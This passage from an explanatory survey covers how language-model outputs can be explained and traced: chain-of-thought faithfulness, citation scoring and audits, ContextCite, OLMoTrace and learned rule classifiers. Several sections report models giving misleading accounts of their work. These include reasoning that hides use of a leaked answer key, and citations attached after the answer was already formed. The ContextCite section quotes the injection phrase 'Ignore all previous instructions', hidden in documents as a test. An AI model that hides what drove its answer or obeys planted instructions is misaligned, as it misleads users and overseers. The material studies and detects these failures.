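The steps therefore seem to matter more on harder tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in GSM8K were wrong numbers or operations while the others were misleading statements. In a further experiment, misleading statements caused wrong answers in only 6.5% of GSM8K cases, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a difficult arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. But the type of error also matters, since misleading statements caused wrong answers in only 19% to 24% of cases on that task and two similar ones, much less often than wrong numbers did. The 40.9% may also be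 somewhat high, because human annotators disagreed about 40% of the cases in one BIG-Bench Hard sample that a simple rule had marked as carried-over errors.

Jia and Mu's experiment doesn't quite support their claim that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can redo the calculation or notice that the altered step is wrong. Recovering from an error shows that the model can manage without a step, but the original step may still have influenced the original answer. This matters for newer models because training in reasoning can make them better at recovering. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs carried fewer errors through to its answers.

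Other research suggests that difficulty matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A network has a limited number of layers to compute each token, so it may be able to do a long calculation only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. On easier questions, the model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, producing text that Boppana and colleagues call "performative".

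Incomplete reasoning can also be useful to someone who monitors a model. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the argument that the text only has to correlate with behaviour that matters for safety, even if it doesn't mirror the internal computation. If a model writes that it will use a leaked answer key, this is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the tests with hints show that not mentioning a key is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

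### Programs written by language models

A more reliable approach is to have the language model write a program and let other software compute the answer, as in MathQA. Young describes one such framework, Faithful CoT, which Qing Lyu and other researchers proposed. The model translates the question into Python code or logical statements, and an interpreter or solver works out the answer. Because the answer comes from running the program, this part of the explanation is faithful by design. Young notes that the approach doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

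How the model translates a problem into a program remains opaque. Take the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", which a model should translate as encouraged(secretary, manager). If it misreads the passive and writes encouraged(manager, secretary), the solver will reason correctly from the wrong fact. A reader can see the mistake in the program but not what caused it. Similarly, a model swayed by a hint could write a program that leads to the hinted answer, and running the program would not reveal the hint.

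A model could also work out the answer internally and write a program that just prints it. For the fence problem, the program "fencing = 21" gives the right answer without explaining it. Readers can detect this by reading the code or changing the inputs. If the field's area were 40 square feet instead of 10, the MathQA program would give a width of 2 feet and a fence of 24 feet, while the other program would still print 21.

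## How can generated text be traced to its sources?

Nobody can translate most of what chatbots write into a program, so the provenance of such text is usually a source. Suppose a chatbot writes "The secretary encouraged the manager" and adds a link to a document. A reader could take the link to mean any of three things:

- The document supports the sentence.
- The model used the document to write the sentence.
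- The sentence, or part of it, appears in the model's training data.

A document can support a sentence, the model can use the document to write it, and the sentence can match the training data, and each of these can be true without the others. A document can support a sentence that the model wrote from memory. A model can also misread a document it uses and write a sentence that the document contradicts. A sentence that matches the training data word for word may be false. Most work on citations concerns support, and researchers have built separate tools to test whether a model used a document and to search the training data.

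### Scoring citations

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches for relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested a typical RAG system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. It cuts Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, picks 30 of them with BM25, and uses a second ranking model to choose the best five. The language model receives these five with the question and writes an answer with citations. Other systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Their citations can be correct, but they can't show what the model used to write the answer.

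Evaluators usually check support with an NLI model, which takes the cited passage as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. They report two scores:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{statements with a supporting citation}}{\text{all statements}}$$

For example, suppose an answer makes four statements. The first has two citations that both support it, the second has two but only one supports it, the third has one that doesn't support it, and the fourth has none. Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%. Two of the four statements have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%.

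These averages don't reflect how much each statement matters. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which add almost nothing to what the question already says. Precision could still be 100%, even though "three months", the only part the user asked about, has no citation.

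The NLI model can also be inaccurate. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether a source supports a sentence. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard NLI model | 0.904 | 0.531 |
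| NLI model trained on fact-checking data | 0.897 | 0.720 |
| MiniCheck, built to check support | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| BERTScore, similarity of token vectors | 0.692 | 0.909 |
| Shared words | 0.634 | 0.802 |

The standard NLI model scored highest on short claims but performed close to chance on LFQA, where even counting shared words worked much better. Answer length alone doesn't explain this, because the same model did best on another set of long answers, and letting it read more of the text didn't help. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, though not always the best. Asking a large language model to judge support avoided the sharp drop in performance on LFQA, but it cost about 100 times as much and could give different judgments on the same text. Ding and colleagues recommend testing a scorer on the kind of data it will judge.

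### How often do citations fail?

Audits of real systems give very different failure rates, partly because they count different things. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged over 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them. An answer with several good citations can still count towards the 31%.

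In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) counted individual claims instead. They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with about 4.1% of all claims and did not address another 7.0%. Some of that 7.0% may be audit errors, because the software could have missed part of a page. Claims that cited credible websites were not much more likely to be supported, so choosing better sources wouldn't solve the problem.

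The worst results come from research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the sentences that cited them. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

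Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, but their method probably exaggerates the problem. They checked each sentence against one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could be judged unsupported by both. More searching may well produce more such sentences. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have applied to all of them.

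Other tests of research agents have given results that vary too widely to support a single failure rate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.

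An audit can also be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to any existing work. After a reader asked about the numbers, the researchers traced every one of these citations to a reference in the papers' source files and found errors in their own software. They withdrew the figure, though they still found some fabricated references.

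### Citations added after the fact

Even a correct citation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then search for a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. They call this post-rationalisation. The resulting citation looks the same as one for an answer drawn from the passage.

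To test for it, they used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They then asked the question again to see whether the model cited that document for the same phrase. It did so in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited the document for something else. These rates cover only the cases where the phrase appeared in the new answer.

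In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

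When Khan and Bhuyan added four words to a passage that the answer had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on one based on other web text. They describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the three datasets combined give 13%, which is closer to one in eight.

They also ran the same prompt without the added words, a control that the original test lacked. This control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. After the researchers added words to these passages, the new answer cited the passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, but the figure was already 100% without the added words, because they had picked passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

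Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make it cite sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. However, the agents received fixed passages and couldn't search, so the result may not hold when they search as they normally do.

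These percentages show that matching words affect which passage the model cites, but they don't measure the share of citations that are unfaithful. Even if the citation moved, the model may have read the Ledger article when it first answered, and an answer whose citation stayed the same may have come from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain words from the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

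### ContextCite

A more direct way to test whether a model used a source is to remove it and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write this leave-one-out score as

$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

Here $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ all the sources in the prompt and $s_i$ the source removed. The method needs an extra run of the model for every source, and it fails when two sources contain the same information, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

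Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once:

1. ContextCite splits the documents in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
2. It removes a random subset of them. All subsets are equally likely, so about half of the sources are missing on average.
3. It keeps the original response and computes the probability $p$ that the model would write it from what remains. It records the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit.
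4. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a sparse linear model to the log-odds, much as LIME does for words. The weight of each source is its score.

ContextCite explains one sentence of a response using the probability of that sentence given the text before it. Most sentences depend on only a few sources, so a sparse model can work with few removals. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

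Suppose two sources, A and B, both state that the secretary encouraged the manager. The log-odds of the answer are 3 (a probability of about 95%) if at least one source is in the prompt, and −1 (about 27%) if both are missing. The table compares these log-odds with the best linear fit when all four subsets of the sources count equally and there is no penalty on the weights.

| Sources in the prompt | Log-odds | Linear fit |
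|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 4 |
| A only | 3 | 2 |
| B only | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, which suggests that the model used neither. The linear fit gives each a weight of 2, because the log-odds average 3 with A in the prompt and 1 without it (the average of 3 and −1), and likewise for B. ContextCite's penalty on large weights would pull both somewhat below 2.

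The weight of 2 is an average over subsets, so it doesn't predict the effect of deleting A from the full prompt. The linear model predicts a fall from 4 to 2, but the real log-odds stay at 3. Both methods are right, but leave-one-out shows whether the model would still give the answer without A, while ContextCite shows whether A tends to matter when other sources may be missing too.

ContextCite also struggles if many sources repeat the same fact. With three copies and the same log-odds as before, each copy gets a weight of 1. With five, each gets 0.25, because a random half of the sources nearly always includes at least one copy. The penalty may then reduce the weights to zero. This could easily happen, since a web search often returns several articles that report the same fact.

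AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores more than 300 times as fast as computing them directly. It reuses calculations for the unchanged start of the prompt and replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family. It also removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the most important ones. But it has the same problem with repeated facts as leave-one-out scoring. If two sentences in a paragraph state the same fact, removing the paragraph makes the answer much less likely, but removing either sentence alone has no effect.

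Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and the smaller Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. With 32 removals, it found sources that mattered more to the response than those found by attention, gradients or text similarity. Attention did almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. Both the test and ContextCite's own scores measure how much a source matters by removing it, so the results show that the linear model can predict the effect of new removals, but they don't show how the language model combined the sources.

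ContextCite is most useful when the source that influenced an answer doesn't support it. Suppose a model is given the sentence "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", misinterprets the passive, and answers that the manager encouraged the secretary. A search for documents that support this answer would find nothing. ContextCite should still give a high weight to the misinterpreted sentence, so the user can see the mistake. If the model's answer came from its training rather than the sources, no source should get a high weight.

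Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to check answers. They gave Llama the highest-scoring sources for its own answer and asked it whether the answer followed from them. Llama distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better this way than when it was given the whole prompt again. They also hid malicious instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", in documents to change the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

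### OLMoTrace

ContextCite can't identify a source that isn't in the prompt. Influence functions can estimate the effect of training examples, but they take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens for every response. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the training data for exact copies of parts of a response. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

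Reading all of this for every response would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the entire training data is "the manager was encouraged by the secretary". The sorted list is:

- by the secretary
- encouraged by the secretary
- manager was encouraged by the secretary
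- secretary
- the manager was encouraged by the secretary
- the secretary
- was encouraged by the secretary

Suppose the model writes "the secretary encouraged the manager". In the alphabetical list, this phrase belongs right after "the secretary". The longest match for the start of any phrase is always in an entry next to the phrase's place in the list, and here that match is "the secretary". OLMoTrace repeats the search from each later word of the response and discards any match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves "the secretary", "encouraged" and "the manager".

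The example also shows OLMoTrace's main weakness. The training sentence means the same as the model's, but the tool finds only three fragments because the word order differs.

A real response has many short matches like these, so OLMoTrace keeps only the most distinctive ones. It multiplies the relative frequencies of each match's tokens in the training data and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. These matches tend to be long or contain rare words. For each match, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, picked at random if there are more. It then ranks all the retrieved documents with BM25 by how well they fit the user's prompt and the response. Over 98 conversations with an average response of 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

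Many of the retrieved documents are only loosely related to the response. In an early version, a human expert rated their relevance from 0 to 3, and the scores averaged 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. Liu and colleagues later adjusted the settings using ratings from GPT-4o, whose average score for the top five rose from 1.28 to 1.50.

Matching generated text to training documents has three suggested uses. Someone who reads in a model's answer that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a training document with the same words and see which website it came from. A phrase that seems original may be a copy, as when a story in the style of Tolkien contained "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in fan fiction about hobbits. When OLMo solved a math competition problem, one of its calculations appeared word for word in the data from the last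 stage of training.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used OLMoTrace on more than 26,000 responses to moral dilemmas in six languages. Only about 3% of the text overlapped word for word with the training data. They conclude that the model forms abstractions and doesn't just reproduce its training data. The low overlap rules out widespread copying, but close paraphrases of training documents would also have low overlap.

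A match also doesn't show that the document caused the output. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes, or even as evidence that the response is true. Outsiders also can't run such a search on a model whose training data is secret, as it is for most commercial chatbots.

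### Code with renamed variables

Programmers who reuse code often rename its variables, and a language model may do the same to fit the user's program. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how renaming affects OLMoTrace. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the repeated words with random strings, and tested whether OLMoTrace could find the piece that each fragment came from.

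They compared OLMoTrace with their own system, HybridSourceTracker, which first uses a neural network to turn the fragment into a vector and finds the 100 pieces of code with the most similar vectors. It then ranks these 100 with Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing removes spaces and comments, turns every run of five characters into a number, and keeps a sample of the numbers as the code's fingerprints. Two pieces of code count as similar if they share many fingerprints. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage, so 100% means the right piece always comes first.

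| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

A fragment of seven tokens rarely contains a renamed variable, so OLMoTrace can match it whole. A longer fragment usually contains several, and each one interrupts the match. The short stretches that still match also appear in many other programs, so the true source is hard to identify. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints that include it, so Winnowing can still use the rest.

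The comparison somewhat favours HybridSourceTracker, because the researchers renamed words in only half of its fragments, while the figures for OLMoTrace are for renamed code. But this can't explain most of the gap, since raising the chance of replacing a word from 10% to 60% lowered the hybrid system's average score by only four points. A bigger limitation is that the fragments came from existing code, not from a language model. Every fragment therefore had a known source, whereas code from a model may combine many sources or have no identifiable source.

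### Fact-checking, copyright, credit and memorisation

Word scores are little help to someone who needs a document to read, quote or compare with the output.

Fact-checkers need a source that supports the claim, whether or not the model used it. A citation that the model adds after writing a claim is fine for this purpose if the document is reliable and supports the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every important claim to specific evidence, show where sources contradict each other, and make the links quick to check. A link to a long report doesn't meet these conditions if the reader has to search it for the relevant sentence.

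Copyright questions begin with a comparison between the output and an earlier work. A match can show that the texts are the same, but Gurioli and colleagues note that whether reuse counts as plagiarism also depends on the licence, attribution and context. Their system leaves that judgment to people, but it can help a programmer find the original code and check its licence before using the output.

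Crediting a source requires the name of its author or publisher, which a search can find if the training data includes it. But naming a source may not bring it any readers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. At least half of the pages that the overviews cited carried advertising, so their publishers lose money when people read the summary and don't click.

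Showing that a model has memorised a text requires finding the text in its training data and ruling out coincidence. A long match with unusual wording is strong evidence, while a match on a common seven-word phrase is almost no evidence. Gurioli and colleagues say that even a close match from their system doesn't establish memorisation, because similar code can arise independently. A stronger test is to give the model the beginning of the document and see whether it continues with the same words.

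## How can a model be built from rules it learns?

Rules can cover every input, whereas a list of sources explains one piece of text and a program like MathQA's answers one question. Declarative induction learns such rules from examples. If the rules also make the predictions, they are both the model and its explanation. Rules that researchers extract from an existing network, by contrast, may misdescribe it.

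### One rule for contracts

Suppose a company wants to find every sentence in its contracts that deals with communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically". Two rules might do most of the work:

$$\text{communication}(x)\leftarrow\text{sends}(x)\wedge\text{message}(x)$$

$$\text{communication}(x)\leftarrow\text{notifies}(x)$$

Here $x$ is a sentence, and "sends", "message" and "notifies" are predicates, which are tests that are true or false of it. "Sends" checks whether the verb means sending, "message" whether the thing sent is a message, and "notifies" whether the verb is one like "notify". If everything to the right of an arrow is true, the left side is true too. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and joining tests with it is called conjunction. Two rules with the same conclusion form a disjunction, because either rule is enough to reach it.

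A rule fires when all its conditions hold. The first rule fires for the sentence about notices. Neither rule fires for "Electricity is transmitted by cable", which has a verb of sending but no message.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for such rules automatically. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) defines the task with background facts $B$, positive examples $P$ and negative examples $N$. The goal is a set of rules $R$ that, together with $B$, entails every example in $P$ and none in $N$. For the contracts, $B$ would list which predicates are true of each sentence. The shorter rule communication(x) ← sends(x) fails because it also covers the electricity sentence, and adding "message" excludes that sentence.

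One wrong label can make this task impossible. If an annotator mistakenly marks "Notices may be sent by post" as a negative example, no rule can separate it from the positive example, because all their predicates match.

### Making logic trainable

Gradient training tolerates some wrong labels because it lowers the average error and doesn't require a perfect fit. But it works by small adjustments, and a rule is normally either in the program or not. Evans and Grefenstette therefore generate many candidate rules from a template and give each one a weight between 0 (off) and 1 (on), so that training can gradually increase the weights of the useful rules.

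"And" also needs a soft version that accepts values between 0 and 1. Two common choices are the product, $xy$, and the Łukasiewicz version, $\max(0,x+y-1)$. For truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, they give 0.72 and 0.7. Both agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not", because "$x$ or $y$" is false only when both $x$ and $y$ are false. With the product, 0.9 or 0.8 gives $1-0.1\times0.2=0.98$.

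After training, the candidates with switches near 1 become plain rules and the others disappear. If many switches stop about halfway between 0 and 1, the plain rules may classify texts differently from the trained soft model.

Evans and Grefenstette's system still performed reasonably with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. Its main limit was memory, which restricted it to predicates with at most two arguments. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, point out that the system needs a parameter for every candidate program, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

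Sen and colleagues also let training choose the shape of "and". Their version is

$$f(x,y)=\beta-w_1(1-x)-w_2(1-y)$$

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. Training adjusts $\beta$ and the two weights, but only within constraints. If values of at least 0.9 count as true and values of at most 0.1 as false, the output must be true when both inputs are true and false when either is false. For example, $\beta=1.5$ and $w_1=w_2=2$ satisfy this. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1, inputs of 1 and 0.1 give 0, and inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5.

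Without the constraints, training could set $w_2$ to zero, and the printed rule would then list a condition that has no effect on the output. The constraints prevent this, so the rule can be read roughly as an ordinary "and". The method improved on the best earlier rule-based results for filling in missing facts in databases by 4% to 16%.

### Experts who accept and edit rules

*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) applied learned rules to contracts, using 28,174 sentences from 149 of IBM's procurement contracts as training data. A parser identified who does what to whom in each sentence, which supplied the predicates. Some predicates test the verb's tense, voice or negation, while others look up the verb, its subject or its object in hand-made dictionaries. A neural learning method combined 183 predicates into 188 weighted rules for the label "communication". The greater the total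 weight of the rules a sentence satisfies, the more likely it is to get the label.

A sum over 188 rules is hard to follow, so the researchers asked four data scientists to use a tool called HEIDL to turn it into a short list without weights, in which one matching rule is enough to assign the label. For each rule, HEIDL shows its accuracy, up to four sentences the rule labels correctly and up to four it labels wrongly. Users can accept or reject a rule after seeing what it would add to the rules they have already accepted. They can also add or remove a predicate and see which sentences' labels change. Each data scientist spent about 30 minutes and kept five to eight rules.

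The test set was 1,259 sentences from 11 contracts that didn't involve IBM. The neural baseline was an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sentence word by word.

| Model | F1 on other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| 188 weighted rules | 0.67 |
| Rules from all four experts | 0.55 |
| Rules from three experts (average) | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 0.44 |
| Best unweighted rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
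| Rules from one expert (average) | 0.32 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the experts' combined rules beat the LSTM. But the weighted rules they started from did better still, so making the model readable lowered its score by 12 points. The LSTM was also a fairly weak baseline, since BERT already existed.

The advantage of teams should also be treated with some caution. The experts worked separately, and the researchers combined their rules afterwards. One expert's rules covered everything the others' rules did, so larger teams may have scored higher mainly because they were more likely to include that expert. A company with one average expert would have done better with the automatic selection.

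### Learning where a negation ends

Learned rules can also handle one step in a larger system. A program that judges sentiment by counting favourable and unfavourable words must determine which words a "not" reverses. A common solution is a fixed rule, such as reversing the sentiment of the next four words. In *Learning Interpretable Negation Rules via Weak Supervision at Document Level*, Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann (2019) learned the rules from only a rating for each document.

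They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. The program reads a document word by word and marks each word as negated or not, based only on that word and the previous decision. The reward comes mainly at the end and measures how much closer the marks bring the predicted sentiment to the rating. If the rating is 1.0 and the prediction improves from 0.2 to 0.7, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so the reward is $0.8-0.3=0.5$.

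The result is a table with a value for each possible decision, and the program picks the higher one. These are some of the entries it uses for "this beautiful movie isn't good but fantastic":

| Word | Previous word negated? | Value of negating | Value of not negating |
|---|---|---|---|
| isn't | No | 0.0700 | 0.0456 |
| good | Yes | 0.0578 | 0.0322 |
| but | Yes | 0.0120 | 0.0365 |
| fantastic | No | −0.0181 | 0.1708 |

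The word "isn't" starts a negation, "good" continues it and "but" ends it. On film reviews, the learned rules had an average squared error of 0.862, compared with 0.904 for the best fixed rule and 0.913 for ignoring negation. The gain over fixed rules was about as large for airport reviews, but only 0.19% for financial announcements.

These rules may describe more than negation, because training rewards any reversal that improves the sentiment score, including one that compensates for an error in the sentiment dictionary. The program's marks overlapped with those of two human raters by only 19% to 25%, but this is weak evidence against the rules because the raters agreed with each other on only about half of the negated words. Each entry in the table is easy to read, but there can be two for every word in the vocabulary, so nobody will read them all.

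### Rules in ordinary language

All of these systems need somebody to define the possible tests in advance. A word list can identify verbs of sending, but it can't reliably recognise sarcasm. A large language model can propose rules in ordinary language and judge whether a text meets them.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, leave those two jobs to a language model and combine the rules with simple statistics:

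1. The language model reads 20 training examples and proposes five rules.
2. It applies every rule to every training text. The result $z_j$ is +1 if rule $j$ points to the positive class, −1 if it points to the negative class and 0 if it doesn't apply. RLIE drops rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the texts.
3. Logistic regression learns a weight $\beta_j$ for each rule and a constant $b$.
4. The language model sees the 20 examples with the largest errors and revises the rules or adds new ones. RLIE keeps at most ten rules and repeats the process from step 2.

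The probability of the positive class is then

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_j\beta_j z_j\big)}$$

One task is to predict which of two tweets people shared more. A rule favouring a personal voice that conveys authenticity had a weight of 0.223, and one favouring clarity had 0.178. When no other rule applies and $b$ is zero, the second tweet has a 0.60 probability of being the more shared one if both rules point to it, and 0.51 if the authenticity rule points to it but the clarity rule points to the first.

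Over six tasks, which included spotting fake reviews and AI-written text, the weighted rules averaged 73.5% accuracy with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 64.7% when the same model was asked directly. The model averaged 70.8% when it was given the finished rules and made the decision itself, and 68.6% when the prompt also included the weights. It was therefore better at judging one rule at a time than at weighing them all. RLIE did not compare the rules with a fine-tuned network such as BERT, so these figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules.

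Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, arrange the tests in a decision tree. At each branch, a language model answers a yes/no question about the text, and the answer determines which question comes next. To find a good question, their method measures how mixed the classes are in each resulting group:

$$\text{Gini}=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis. A question splits them into a yes group of 40, of whom 30 have tuberculosis, and a no group of 60, of whom 20 do. The groups score 0.375 and 0.444, and their average weighted by size is 0.417, compared with 0.5 before the split.

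The search starts by asking whether the text belongs to "the positive class", without telling the model what that class is. The language model then compares correct and incorrect answers and rewrites the question. In one run on patient descriptions, the first rewrite covered severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever, and the second covered only coughing up blood. The score fell from 0.495 to 0.468 over the two rewrites.

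In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a decision set, an unordered collection of rules. Each rule has a trigger and exceptions. For example, one rule predicts that a cancer patient will be readmitted to hospital if they go home while the disease is unstable, unless the patient is stable and has not started treatment. If no rule applies, the text gets a default label.

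When a rule applies where it shouldn't, a language model adds an exception, and when the rules miss a case, it writes a new rule. The method then searches for the best small set of rules. Because each rule applies independently of the others, the language model only has to judge each one once per text. With 20 candidate rules, that is 20 judgements per text, and ordinary software can then work out the result for any of the million or so possible sets.

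### The cost in accuracy

The table compares the trees and decision sets with the best fine-tuned network in the same study. The trees use GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, and the largest settings that Grari and colleagues tried on each dataset.

| Source | Task | Rules | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grari and colleagues | Tuberculosis or allergy, accuracy | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| Grari and colleagues | Spam, accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
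| Grari and colleagues | Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, accuracy | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Grari and colleagues | Customers who leave a bank, accuracy | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| Grari and colleagues | Film reviews, accuracy | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | NLI on contracts, macro F1 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Acceptance of scientific papers, macro F1 | 0.795 | 0.825 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hospital readmission, macro F1 | 0.597 | 0.630 |

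Readable rules usually lower accuracy by a few points, and by up to eight on the harder tasks. The choice of language model also affects accuracy. With four small models, the trees averaged 72.8% accuracy on tuberculosis, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary decision tree that splits on single words.

The one clear win, on film reviews, is weak evidence that the rules help. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 95.7% when simply asked for the sentiment, so most of the advantage over BERT and RoBERTa came from using that model. BERT and RoBERTa also had only 600 training examples.

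Zhou and colleagues recover the lost accuracy in two further stages. They train a smaller model on reasoning that a larger one wrote with the rulebook in its prompt, then improve the smaller model with reinforcement learning. The final system scores 0.851, 0.825 and 0.652 on the three tasks, equal to or slightly better than the fine-tuned network. It no longer has the rulebook in its prompt, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it has absorbed the rules and still follows them. However, the rules now only describe the behaviour of the model that makes the predictions, so their fidelity is an open question, as it is for a surrogate.

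### Readable rules with opaque conditions

Even when the rules make the prediction, a reader may not know why a condition counted as true. In the contract example, a dictionary lookup determines whether "transmit" is a verb of sending, but in a tree of questions, a neural network determines whether an email is promotional. The network might classify an email as promotional because of its capital letters. All the doubts about the original black box also apply to this smaller judgement.

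This matters more when a single question largely determines the label. For spam, the average path through the trees of depth three was 1.14 questions long, so most emails were labelled from a single answer. In the extreme case, a tree could consist of the single question "Is this review favourable?", which would be easy to read but would not explain what made the review favourable.

Grari and colleagues concede that the language model can still make mistakes or invent things at a branch, but they reply that people can contest a decision by disputing the conditions behind it. This reply is strong when the conditions are concrete. A patient who never mentioned coughing up blood can point to the text, and a doctor can check it without knowing anything about the network. The reply is much weaker for RLIE's rule about tweets that convey authenticity, because two readers could disagree without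 either being clearly wrong. Concrete questions are therefore worth some loss of accuracy if people need to challenge the outcome.

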